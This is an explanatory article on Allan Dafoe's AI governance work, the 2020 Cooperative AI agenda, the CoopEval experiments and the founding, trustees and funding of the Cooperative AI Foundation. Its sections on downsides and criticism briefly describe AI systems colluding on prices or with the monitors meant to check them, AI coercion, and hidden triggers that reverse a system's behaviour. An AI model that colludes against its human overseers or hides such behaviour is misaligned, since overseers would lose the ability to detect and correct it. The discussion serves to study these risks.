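# Allan Dafoe, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cooperative AI Foundation

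## Dafoe's work on AI governance before the 2020 agenda

The Cooperative AI Foundation is a UK charity that funds research on how AI systems, people and institutions can cooperate. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research organisation that studies AI governance, meaning the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. The political scientist Allan Dafoe founded the Centre at the University of Oxford and later co-founded the Foundation.

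Dafoe studied war before either organisation existed. *Allan Dafoe*, a short biography on the national security site Lawfare, lists research on the liberal peace (the pattern that liberal democracies rarely fight one another), on reputation and honour as motives for war, and on the role of technology in shaping history. Scholars of war have a detailed theory of why parties fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all, and Dafoe uses some of its vocabulary in his writing on AI.

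### The bargaining account of war

In a cooperation problem, several parties could all be better off but cannot easily reach that outcome. They usually have mixed motives, meaning their interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two states in a border dispute both want to avoid a war, but each wants more of the land.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, pointed out that each side's hope of gaining from a war is not enough to explain why two such states would fight if their leaders are rational. War destroys things, so some peaceful division should leave both sides better off than fighting would. If the whole prize is worth 1, state A wins a war against state B with probability *p*, and A and B lose *a* and *b* respectively from the fighting itself, then A expects *p* − *a* from war and B expects 1 − *p* − *b*. Any settlement that gives A a share between *p*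 − *a* and *p* + *b* is better than war for both of them.

With a prize of 100, even odds and a war cost of 10 each, both sides expect 40 from fighting. Any split that gives each side between 40 and 60 is better for both than war. Higher costs of war widen this range.

The result depends on three assumptions: both sides know there is one true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently; neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake; and the parties can divide the prize. Fearon thinks all three are mild. Even when a prize looks indivisible, states can compensate each other or link one issue to another. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts they could not split.

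Fearon finds two good explanations for why rational parties miss the deal. One is private information. If each side were sure of winning, each would insist on at least 90, and no division of 100 could satisfy them both. But rational parties who know the same facts should agree on the odds, so at least one must know something the other doesn't. Telling the other side isn't enough, because a state that wants better terms has reason to exaggerate its strength. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan of attack, but the Russians would not have believed Japan's claims without proof, and explaining the plan would have spoiled it.

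The other answer is a commitment problem, a failure to cooperate because a party cannot make its promise or threat believable. Fearon's example is two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. In the numbers above, suppose that striking first raises a side's chance of winning from 50 to 65 per cent. Each side now expects 55 from a surprise attack, and no division of 100 gives both that much. Both would still do better with an even split than with open war, but neither can trust the other to keep to it.

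Shifts in power over time can do the same damage. Suppose two states divide a prize of 100 in each of three years. If they go to war, each side loses 10, once, and the winner takes the whole prize from then on. The odds are even now, but from next year the rising state would have a 90% chance of winning. The declining state expects 140 from fighting now (half of 300, less 10). If it waits, it can get at most all of this year's 100 plus about 10 over the following two years, because fighting next year would bring it only 10 (a tenth of 200, less 10). So it fights now, although an even split of the 300 would have given each side 150. The rising state would promise that split today, but it would have no reason to honour it next year.

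Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that scholars had relied too heavily on private information to explain war. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, seventy lasted at least five years, by which time fighters usually understand each other well. Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain about Hitler's aims. Powell traced several kinds of war to one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power that neither side can bargain around. He also argued that disputes over prizes that cannot be divided, a third explanation that Fearon had found less convincing, are commitment problems too. He did not dismiss information, but if he is right about commitment, better communication will often not be enough, and the parties will need something that holds them to their word.

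### From Yale to Oxford

In 2017 Dafoe was an assistant professor of political science at Yale and a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group whose research included superintelligent AI. That year he told a conference in Boston that superhuman AI could destabilise international politics and that the world needed research on "AI grand strategy" (Dafoe, 2017). He was already explicitly concerned with cooperation. According to the notice for *Governing the AI Revolution*, a talk at Stanford's CISAC from his time at Yale, he was asking what "conflict and cooperation challenges" the main actors would face and how they could avoid an international arms race.

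The Centre grew out of the Governance of AI Program at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which called Dafoe the program's co-director in an update on the end of 2017. In 2018 the group renamed itself the "Center for the Governance of AI", partly to signal its growth, according to its annual report (GovAI, 2018). It had Dafoe as director and a core of five full-time researchers, and its funders included the Open Philanthropy Project, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute. Dafoe was not the only founder, as GovAI's *Team* page credits Jade Leung, who joined as a project manager, with helping to co-found and lead it.

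Dafoe continued to work on similar subjects after he changed employers. The University of Oxford's *Showing articles associated with Allan Dafoe* gives his field as the international politics of transformative AI, with a focus on "the causes of great power cooperation and conflict".

### The 2018 research agenda

Dafoe had a first draft of the new field's questions in July 2017 and published version 1.0, *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, on 27 August 2018 (Dafoe 2018). The agenda separates AI safety, the technical work of building AI that does no harm, from AI governance, which deals with the institutions and contexts around AI. It groups the questions into three clusters. The "technical landscape" covers what AI could do and when. "AI politics" covers how firms, governments, publics and researchers will compete and cooperate. "AI ideal governance" covers what these groups would build together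 if they could cooperate well enough. Dafoe compares the whole to planning a city, which needs people who know the price and strength of steel, people who deal with developers and residents who want different things, and people who draw a plan that the developers and residents might all accept.

Dafoe names four routes to catastrophe: lasting totalitarianism, war between great powers, superhuman AI whose goals don't match human values, and a slow erosion of values as everyone adapts to competition. He argues that all four are externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. He therefore emphasizes institutions, in which he includes norms and political arrangements. He calls building the right ones "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the risks, and thinks that without them it might take a technical miracle. This is a strong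 claim, and the agenda offers little direct argument for it beyond the point about externalities.

Dafoe devotes a section to racing. He defines a technology race as a situation in which being ahead of others brings large gains. Developers or states in a race therefore have reason to sacrifice safety, transparency or accountability for speed, and they end up less cautious than would be best. This has the structure of a cooperation problem, since all of them could gain from more caution but none wants to be the only one to slow down.

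Dafoe calls it plausible that races grow more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks, but he asks whether this conclusion is robust and points to an economic model in which competitors race hardest when they are far apart. If close races are the dangerous ones, he notes, it would arguably be better for leading developers to stop their capabilities from spreading. This implication is awkward for anyone who equates good governance with sharing.

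For ways to avoid or end a race, Dafoe turns to the standard tools of international politics, from informal norms through agreements and treaties to permanent institutions. He offers conjectures about when cooperation on AI is likely:

- The parties see great risks in failing to agree, or large gains from agreeing.
- They otherwise trust each other.
- They share an idea of what compliance means.
- Anyone can verify compliance easily and quickly.
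- A party that the others betray loses little.
- Cheating brings small rewards.

He thought AI looked worse than other domains on the last four. He was more hopeful about the first two, partly because he considered relations between China and the West fairly cooperative by the standards of past arms races. That 2018 judgement has aged worse than the rest of the list.

Most of these conditions fit the bargaining account. Verification addresses the problem of private information, and the gunslingers have less to fear if betrayal would do them little harm. Dafoe also sketches international bodies of increasing strength. The weakest would only set safety standards. A stronger one, which he compares to the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check compliance and authorise sanctions, and another could enforce the rules itself. The strongest would control the technology outright, like the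 Atomic Development Authority that American planners proposed for nuclear energy in 1946. He asks what could persuade great powers to give up that much control, but does not answer.

In the agenda's cluster on ideal governance, Dafoe comes close to treating cooperation as the thing governance must achieve. He expects advanced AI to raise both the gains from cooperating and the losses from failing to, and he thinks it foolish to squabble over relative shares if that makes safe development less likely. Elsewhere he is less committed to cooperation. He writes that security might come from a cooperating world with many powers, but that it might also require concentrating power and authority, and he lists a single actor's "stabilization" of the world among the possible ways out of a race. He also calls ideal governance the least developed part of the agenda. Slides from the following year, *AI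 Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe, 2019), describe good governance as effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive, but do not include cooperation in that list.

One passage of the 2018 agenda sounds, in hindsight, like a plan for the Foundation. Dafoe asks whether AI could help parties cooperate by advising them, mediating their disputes or finding gains that strangers could share. He asks whether cheap monitoring could make agreements easier to check, and whether contracts adjudicated by an AI system could overcome commitment problems by including heavy penalties. He adds that great powers need this most because no court has authority over them. He also asks whether AI that makes people wiser might arrive before AI that can win a cyberwar with a first strike.

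But these questions belong to the cluster on the technical landscape and are mainly about what the technology will be like. Dafoe does not propose training AI systems to cooperate in that cluster. He comes closest in the pages on ending races, where he calls for both technical and governance research to find agreements that states could verify.

### The 2020 "Theory of Impact" essay

Two years later, Dafoe wrote *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020), a shorter piece mainly for readers who worry about humanity's long-term future. It focuses less on treaties and more on which picture of AI to plan for. Many of those readers pictured one or a few superintelligent systems that escape human control. Dafoe took this seriously but described two other possibilities. One is a diverse global ecology of AI systems with no single system in charge. In the other, AI is a general purpose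 technology like electricity or steam, and even mundane versions of it change economies and armies.

How people picture AI affects what they count as a risk. They usually think of misuse, where somebody means harm, or of accidents, where somebody was careless. Dafoe added structural risk, which arises from the conditions a technology creates. The combustion engine, for example, contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, but it is hard to name anyone who should have acted differently. If AI is similar, working with the leading laboratories will not be enough, and existing social institutions matter much more.

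Here Dafoe draws explicitly on the theory of war, writing that new technology can shift power between states and that such shifts create commitment problems that can lead to war. He cites an earlier work by Powell, from 1999; in 2018 he had used the term "commitment problems" without citing Powell or Fearon. He also generalises the argument about racing, saying that competition that pushes developers to cut safety can push them to give up anything else that slows them down. He mentions privacy and relative equality as values that economic competition may already be eroding.

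The essay is much more modest than the agenda about what research can deliver. Dafoe regards international control of AI as one of the most important problems in the field, yet predicts that any blueprint written many years ahead is almost sure to fail. He compares it to the attempt to control nuclear weapons in 1945 and 1946, which depended on personalities, bluffs and technical details that nobody could have foreseen. He guesses that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research comes from trained people, contacts and credibility rather than the written results. He counts "a more cooperative worldview" among the assets that research can give to future decision-makers. On this view, founding organisations and training people are a large part of the work.

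In the essay, Dafoe uses the idea of an ecology of many AI systems to argue that the field should recruit a wider range of experts. The Foundation later made the interaction of such systems a central concern. Dafoe also mentions that technical advances in verification could help countries coordinate, but he doesn't develop the point. Three months later, in December 2020, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) took up cooperation as a research problem for computer scientists.

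## The 2020 agenda and its case that cooperation needs institutions

Seven of the eight people who wrote the 2020 agenda had posts at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Dafoe was the only one from the Centre. Dafoe and colleagues define Cooperative AI as AI research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. The definition covers machines that can cooperate, tools that help people cooperate (such as translation software), and research into how cooperation works.

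### Why AI researchers should study cooperation

Dafoe and his seven co-authors thought AI researchers had worked hard on the intelligence of single systems and too little on the ability of groups to solve shared problems. The field's famous successes were in chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Researchers had a good reason to like such games, since two-player conflict is unusually easy to analyze mathematically, but a system can't learn to cooperate from them because the players have no shared interests.

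Such games are also rare. A third player usually gives some pair a reason to team up, if only against the remaining player. Even with just two players who have two options each, the great majority of the 144 games that differ in how the players rank the outcomes contain some common interest.

To check whether their field leaned towards conflict, Dafoe and colleagues sorted papers by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" and looked at who cited them. Papers in machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) gave 10–15% of their multi-agent citations to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent papers. Keywords are a rough measure, and 10–15% is still a minority, so this is evidence of little more than a tilt.

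Their argument from timing doesn't depend on the count. Cooperation relies on shared vocabularies, precedents and protocols, which are hard to change once everyone uses them. If AI systems spread before anyone has thought about how they should deal with one another, society could get stuck with a poor arrangement.

### The four capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues name four things that cooperation requires, and illustrate them with self-driving cars and pandemics.

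**Understanding** means predicting what others will do, often by working out what they want and believe. For example, a self-driving car needs to judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it. Sometimes understanding is enough for cooperation. If one researcher wants to work on a particular problem and a colleague will happily work on anything as long as they do it together, they only need to know each other's preferences.

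**Communication** matters in a pandemic because governments need to tell each other about outbreaks and be believed. Talk works well when interests agree, as when two hunters who can only catch a stag together agree to hunt it. Talk works badly in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. One driver can say they will drive straight on, and the other can pretend not to hear.

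**Commitment** is the ability to make a believable promise or threat. A driver may be willing to let another car cross the lane, but only if that car won't stay in it. The agenda cites Fearon and Powell here, bringing their accounts of war into a research programme for computer scientists.

**Institutions** are the norms, rules or bodies that determine what the parties can do and the consequences of their actions. The example from driving is congestion pricing, which charges people for using busy roads. Dafoe and colleagues also count constitutions, governments and the convention of driving on one side of the road as institutions.

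The agenda defines institutions so broadly that lasting cooperation needs them almost by definition, and it claims only that this is often the case. It also cites a more interesting conjecture from Fearon, that designing institutions, or "changing the game", is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

### Planners and principals

The first three capabilities mostly belong to what the agenda calls the individual perspective, which concerns how one agent can reach its goals among others. Institutions mostly belong to the planner perspective, which concerns how to make a whole population better off. For example, an engineer with the individual perspective builds a car that merges smoothly, while a planner looks for a road price, or a navigation app that spreads traffic so that everyone gains and nobody has a reason to ignore it.

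The two perspectives overlap, since a planner has to know what drivers want and a skilled cooperator can often see what would help the group. But the agenda comes closest to AI governance when it takes the planner's perspective, because regulators and diplomats ask the same question as the planner.

Dafoe and colleagues also separate "vertical" from "horizontal" problems. A vertical problem lies between a machine and its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. AI alignment, the effort to give a machine the goals its principal intends, deals with vertical problems. A horizontal problem involves several principals whose interests all count. Suppose two companies each have an AI negotiator that does what its company wants. Both have solved their vertical problem, but the negotiators may still fail to reach a deal that would benefit both. Dafoe and colleagues largely leave alignment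 to others and take the parties' preferences as given.

Dafoe has since put the point more strongly. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable* (2025), he said that alignment is not sufficient for good outcomes and may not even be necessary, because a globally coordinated humanity that had solved only 90% of it could still limit AI to safe uses. He called global coordination "almost a necessary and sufficient condition", nearly the phrase he had used about institutions in 2018.

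The claim that alignment is not sufficient is more convincing than the claim that it may be unnecessary. Great powers with perfectly obedient AI could still go to war. Dafoe also mentioned the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which individually sensible trading programs caused a sell-off that no trader intended. The second claim assumes that people would know where the safe limits lie, which is hard to know if a misaligned system can hide its faults.

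### A worked Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the agenda's main example of a problem that understanding and communication cannot solve. The illustrative payoffs here have the same structure as the agenda's but use rounder numbers.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

A does better by defecting whether B cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1, although they would each get 3 by cooperating. More talk won't help, since both already know this.

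Suppose B promises to cooperate if A does and to defect otherwise. If the promise is binding, A gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so A cooperates. But B could then get 5 by breaking the promise, so A needs to know that a court, software or something else will enforce it. Parties can also combine such promises. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of American states that have promised to award their presidential electors to the winner of the national vote once enough other states have promised the same.

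A fine is another remedy. With a fine of 2.5, defecting against a cooperator brings 2.5, while cooperating would bring 3. Defecting against a defector brings −1.5, while cooperating would bring 0. Any fine above 2 makes cooperation the better move whatever the other player does. With a fine of only 1.5, each player would still want to defect against a cooperator but not against a defector, which makes the game Chicken. Someone also has to notice the defection and be strong enough to collect the fine.

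The players might instead meet repeatedly, each threatening to defect forever once the other has defected. If the next round is worth a fraction *w* of the present one, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − *w*) and defecting now is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Both equal 6 at *w* = ½, so cooperation can last if the players value the next round at least half as much as the present one. Tit-for-tat, the milder rule of copying the other player's last move, requires *w* to be at least two-thirds, because below that a player could do better by alternating between defecting and cooperating, which yields 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on.

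Repeated play can sustain cooperation without a judge, but only if the players can see and remember what happened. They also must not know which round is the last, or they would defect in it, and therefore in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Permanent defection is also stable, so the players need a shared expectation that they will cooperate. In the agenda's terms, that expectation is a norm, and therefore an institution.

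Each remedy requires governance, because it changes the game and someone or something has to enforce or sustain the change. Dafoe and colleagues hope that technology can do some of this, for example through "smart contracts", programs that carry out an agreement automatically without a central authority. But people would still have to decide what counts as defection, and a program can only act on the information it receives.

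Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that cooperative skill in AI systems is different from niceness. He does not expect niceness to last among competing users, because someone who sends an AI system to bargain wants a faithful delegate rather than a generous one.

Recent experiments support him. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved that each of four remedies (repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts) can in theory make cooperation stable among selfish players. They then had six language models play the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games against one another, with and without these remedies. Tewolde gives the average results in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a post on the Foundation's website, on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means full cooperation. The models scored 0.072 without a remedy, 0.587 with repetition, 0.695 with a mediator who could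 act for the players, and 0.801 with contracts with side payments.

Reputation did much worse, at 0.321. When the models could also trace the histories of their partners' former partners, the score fell to 0.227, perhaps because they struggled to interpret so much information. Tewolde, whose doctoral work the Foundation supports, warns that other versions of each remedy might rank differently.

The team also simulated a population in which the more successful models spread. Cooperation nearly vanished without a remedy, but became almost complete with repetition, mediators or contracts. This is good evidence that rules can matter more than the character of the players. But the software enforced every contract automatically, and outside the laboratory enforcing a contract is often the main difficulty.

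### How cooperation can do harm

Dafoe and colleagues devote a section to three downsides of their own programme.

Cooperation can lead to exclusion and collusion, because those who take part may gain at the expense of everyone else. Criminals use reputation systems too, and bidders can rig an auction. Companies that let AI set their prices might end up colluding without communicating. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) later treated collusion, or unwanted cooperation between AI systems, as its own category of risk.

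Coercion is another, because it uses many of the same skills. The ability to understand a partner's needs also helps in finding an opponent's weaknesses, and methods for making promises believable can also be used to make threats believable.

Cooperation may also depend on coercion and competition, which makes it hard to separate from them. The fine in the worked example is a threat, and contracts work because the parties agree to be punished if they break them. Competition between groups has probably been one of the main drivers of cooperation within them, so training AI systems to cooperate might involve training them to compete.

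The agenda responds to these worries with the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial", which holds that large and widely shared gains in cooperative ability tend to leave people better off overall. It gives three arguments for this hypothesis.

The simplest argument for cooperation is that it helps the cooperators by definition, while the harm to outsiders is a side effect and plausibly smaller. But the definition doesn't show that the benefit is larger than the harm. When companies fix prices, customers usually lose more than the companies gain. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe for 80,000 Hours, raised factory farming, where better cooperation among humans may have harmed animals more than it has helped people. Dafoe accepted this as an example of exclusion and thought it might be a warning for humans, if AI systems come to cooperate much better with each other than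 with us.

Dafoe and colleagues also argue that gains in coercive skill cancel out, as when two chess players both train and stay evenly matched, while gains in cooperative skill add up. Coercive gains cancel only if both sides improve at about the same rate, and Powell's account of war suggests that uneven gains are the dangerous ones. Dafoe and colleagues concede that their argument is weaker for destructive abilities, but they say deterrence will often cancel these out, and observe that nuclear weapons have not made the world more destructive. In 2025 Dafoe took a darker view of the same history, saying that nuclear brinkmanship had arguably caused greater expected harm to humanity than the world wars, because leaders had risked a catastrophe, even though none occurred.

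The historical argument is that larger cooperative structures have repeatedly beaten smaller, rivalrous ones, as in the shifts from single cells to multicellular organisms and from tribes to states. But their success did not necessarily make life better. Large states have fought the largest wars, and Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the health and welfare of the median human probably fell for a long time after the agricultural revolution.

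None of this refutes the hypothesis, and Dafoe and colleagues call for more research on when it holds. In 2025 Dafoe called it "probably true". He compared cooperation to trade, which can hurt people whose partners find someone better but benefits nearly everyone in the end. The comparison is most persuasive when outsiders have something to offer and can find new partners, so it is weaker for farm animals, which cannot find new partners.

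### Criticism and the Foundation's reply

Some critics share the agenda's aims but doubt that achieving them requires special effort. Wiblin suggested that any useful AI agent must learn to cooperate, so companies will pay to develop this skill anyway. Dafoe attributed a stronger version to the researchers Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, who expect very advanced AI to be good at cooperating as a by-product of its general ability. He agreed that some skill will develop without special effort but thought it worth having earlier. He also doubted that AI systems will find it easy to trust each other. Their goals may be stranger than human goals, and a developer could hide a trigger that reverses a system's behaviour, so even opening the system to inspection might not show whether it can be trusted.

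*CoopEval* partly supports both sides. It found that ordinary language models could use contracts and mediators fairly well, which suggests that much of the skill develops by default. But the models hardly cooperated until someone supplied one. If that holds more widely, the case for working on institutions is stronger than the case for training cooperative agents.

Wiblin also objected that calling for a solution to commitment problems is hardly a strategy, as people have failed to find one throughout history. Dafoe agreed that nobody should count on it, but pointed to Shulman's idea that two rival AI systems could jointly build a third, check that it is not secretly biased, and hand their decisions over to it. This would be a very powerful institution in the agenda's sense.

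Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher writing in a personal capacity, reviewed a shorter article by Dafoe and others in *Nature*. He agreed that achieving its goals would make the world better, but was less sure about its preferred method, training several AI systems together by reinforcement learning. He thought it might be better to tune a large language model to be cooperative, using human judgements. *CoopEval* shows how far the subject has since moved towards language models.

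*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021), which Dafoe co-wrote, adds the difficulty that parties who want to cooperate may disagree about which outcome is fair. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome, but many real disputes have several, and a device that enforces agreements does not settle which one to choose. For example, two countries may both want a climate treaty while one thinks cuts should be equal and the other thinks they should reflect past emissions.

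The most serious objection is that cooperative AI could be more dangerous to people. According to Dafoe, the AI safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have argued for roughly the opposite order of development, in which AI becomes brilliant at subjects like materials science but stays socially naive so that humans can manage it. Many safety plans also use some AI systems to monitor others, and these plans fail if the monitors collude with the systems they monitor. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which introduced a test of cooperation based on a board game, acknowledged that it was unclear how to build cooperative abilities without risking collusion against human overseers.

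Dafoe said such collusion was probably one of the biggest downsides of the programme. He still favours the programme because he thinks global coordination matters so much, but this judgement about priorities does not answer the objection.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's answer is differential progress. It says it wants to support research advancing abilities that raise social welfare in many settings, relative to abilities that are equally useful for deception, manipulation or threats. In March 2022, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin discussed how to measure such progress at the Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022) seminars. Tilli (2024), a member of the Foundation's staff, explains why the policy is needed in a personal post, *Cooperative AI*. She wrote that understanding, communication and commitment had struck her as dangerous when she first read about them, and still did.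 But other researchers are developing these abilities anyway, and she sees the field's job as studying them and encouraging the beneficial uses.

The policy is sensible, but someone has to tell the two kinds of ability apart. The 2020 agenda suggests that talk that binds nobody may favour cooperation, because a listener can ignore it. It suggests that commitments that need everyone's consent, such as contracts, may do so too, because one party can make a threat alone. But a price-fixing cartel also has the consent of all its members, so a test based on consent protects only the people inside an agreement.

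The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges in *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of its online course, that there is no clear technical line between cooperation and collusion, and that it is not yet clear what differential progress would look like in this field. It says researchers should weigh the risks whenever they choose a project or decide whether to publish, and should consult colleagues who care about safety. In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, which describes one of its high-priority funding areas, the Foundation invites proposals on whether, and how far, the differential development of beneficial cooperative abilities is possible.

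## How the Foundation was set up and who it shares with the Centre

Dafoe and his co-authors had a first draft of the 2020 agenda in August 2019. When they published it in December 2020, most of the people who would govern the Foundation were already working together.

### From a workshop to a charity

On 12 December 2020, nine researchers held a workshop called "Cooperative AI" at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. According to the workshop's programme, Dafoe and Thore Graepel of DeepMind presented the agenda's open problems. Gillian Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto, spoke on the "normative infrastructure" of cooperation. Fearon, whose account of war the agenda cites, gave a talk on "game play and game design", which are roughly the individual agent's problem of playing a game well and the planner's problem of designing one. The organisers also invited papers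 on commitment problems and institutions, as well as on more technical subjects such as multi-agent learning.

Four of the nine organisers became founding trustees of the Foundation: Dafoe, Hadfield, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Dario Amodei, who was soon leading Anthropic, a new AI company.

The public announcement came on 4 May 2021 in a commentary in *Nature*, which Dafoe, Hadfield, Horvitz and Graepel wrote with two others. They argued that researchers should think of AI as deeply social and work on cooperation among AI systems, cooperation between AI systems and people, and AI tools that help people cooperate. They made much the same case in the 2020 agenda, but the commentary was easier for readers outside computer science to follow.

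The commentary also announced the Foundation. On its first website, the Cooperative AI Foundation described itself as a "forthcoming charitable entity" with an initial commitment of $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit.

The founders set up the Foundation as a company on 30 June 2021, and it became a registered charity on 12 December 2022. It spent £91,509 in the second half of 2022 and £2.35 million in 2023.

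The Charity Commission's *Governing document COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* sets out the charity's two legal purposes. They are to advance education and research, with a focus on cooperative intelligence, and to protect the public by promoting the "use, development and regulation" of AI in safe ways. The Foundation can therefore work on governance directly, without having to justify it as a by-product of computer science.

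### Did the paper lead to the Foundation?

The Centre says on its web page about the 2020 agenda that the paper "resulted in the creation of a $15 million foundation" and, more modestly, that it inspired the Foundation's work. The weaker claim is easy to accept given the Foundation's name, subject and trustees, but the stronger one leaves out where the money and the first staff came from.

The funder wrote in its 2021 statement that it supported the Foundation's mission, and described its own aim as improving the quality of life of future generations. It did not mention the paper.

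It also had an adviser with its own research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk. This London group tries to reduce "s-risks", or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. In 2019 it worked mainly on s-risks from conflicts involving advanced AI, according to its *Our plans for 2020*. At the end of that year it published *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, an agenda by its researcher Jesse Clifton that is usually dated to 2020.

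Clifton asked how powerful AI systems could avoid disastrous conflicts with each other, such as when one side carries out a threat because the other refuses to give in. He wanted research on how such systems could make believable commitments and bargain peacefully. Like Dafoe and colleagues, he drew on the theory of war, including Powell's work on commitment.

The two agendas differ more in motive than in method. Clifton was mainly worried about the worst outcomes, whereas Dafoe and colleagues wanted to raise joint welfare in general. Clifton's agenda came out after Dafoe and colleagues had a draft but a year before they published it, so the dates don't suggest that either agenda was the source of the other.

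Clifton's group is much more clearly linked to the money. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports in its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* that the funder made the $15 million commitment based in part on the Center's recommendations. Three Center staff then formed a team to set up the Foundation. Lewis Hammond, an Oxford doctoral student who had been a summer fellow at the Center that year, joined them later and is now the Foundation's research director.

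The group was also close to the funder, which gave it about $1.24 million, according to a footnote in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR's Annual Report 2021*. Ruairí Donnelly, the chair of the group's board, became the fifth founding trustee. He was the only founding trustee who had not organised the workshop.

Other records fit this account. Amrit Sidhu-Brar was the Foundation's company secretary until 21 November 2022, according to Companies House's *Filing history for COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION (13485176)*. He has also been the Center on Long-Term Risk's director of operations, according to Forethought's page *Amrit Sidhu-Brar*. The Foundation listed Clifton under both organisations when he gave its seminar on differential progress in March 2022.

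That seminar is also a sign that Clifton's group contributed ideas. In its review of 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote that it had begun to clarify what differential progress on cooperation would mean, and that it hoped this work would feed into the Foundation's benchmarks. Differential progress is the Foundation's main answer to the dangers of its field, and it therefore seems to owe at least something to people who had spent years thinking about threats between AI systems.

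Dafoe and his co-authors supplied the framework and attracted well-known trustees. But the funder and its advisers already cared about conflict between AI systems and might have paid for something similar anyway, though probably with a narrower focus, so it is too simple to say that the work "resulted in" the Foundation. In 2021 the same funder also gave $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a laboratory on cooperative AI under Vincent Conitzer, another of the workshop's organisers.

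By then the two groups were working together. Clifton, Dafoe and others wrote the 2021 paper on disagreements about fairness.

### The board

All five prospective trustees took up their posts, and all five were still there at the end of 2023, with Dafoe as chair. The board changed a great deal in 2025. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) gives the dates of the first changes:

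- Amodei resigned on 1 March.
- Hadfield took over from Dafoe as chair on 15 May, and Dafoe stayed on as a trustee.
- Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, joined on the same day.
- Donnelly resigned on 6 June, and Clifton joined that day.

Graepel then joined the board of trustees on 2 October. Norman and Hammond (2025) noted in *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* that he had recently returned to Google DeepMind to lead a team on "post-AGI futures", meaning the world after AI matches people at most tasks.

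OpenCharities' *Cooperative Ai Foundation*, a copy of the charity register from May 2026, lists five trustees: Hadfield, Dafoe, Tang, Clifton and Graepel. It omits Horvitz, although the Foundation's website still listed him that month. Endole's *Cooperative Ai Foundation* shows that he was a director of the company in November 2025, so he probably left in the following months and the website was out of date.

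The trustees set the overall strategy, appoint the executive team and set its pay, approve the main policies and decide on any spending above £200,000. They also make the final decision on larger grants, after a recommendation from a committee that includes outside advisers. The threshold for these grants was £200,000 in 2023 but had fallen to £50,000 by the 2024 report. This gave the trustees much more say, as grants above £50,000 made up about 98% of the money the Foundation awarded to institutions in 2024.

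The trustees are unpaid and do not run the Foundation from day to day. Dafoe, who was chair until 2025, is now one of five trustees who make decisions together, so he has a say in what the Foundation funds but does not control it.

Hammond, who led research, and David Norman, who became managing director in November 2023, jointly headed the executive team for almost three years. In September 2026 the trustees announced the Foundation's first chief executive, Brigit Goebelbecker, who would start in October. Hadfield called this the moment for the Foundation to "accelerate and scale its efforts" (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*). Goebelbecker came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, where she had worked on strategy while it grew from dozens of staff to hundreds. Jade Leung, who helped to found the Centre, is the institute's chief technology officer.

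### The money

The Foundation has had one large backer, which has gone by three names. The Center for Emerging Risk Research became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to *Polaris Ventures*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures.

| | 2022 (July to December) | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Income** | £2.42m | £1.97m | £2.37m |
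| **Spending** | £0.09m | £2.35m | £1.73m |
| **Reserves at year end** | £2.46m | £2.08m | £2.72m |

This funder provided 99% of the Foundation's income in 2023, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023). The funder pays in yearly instalments, and the 2024 instalment was $3.0 million of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million.

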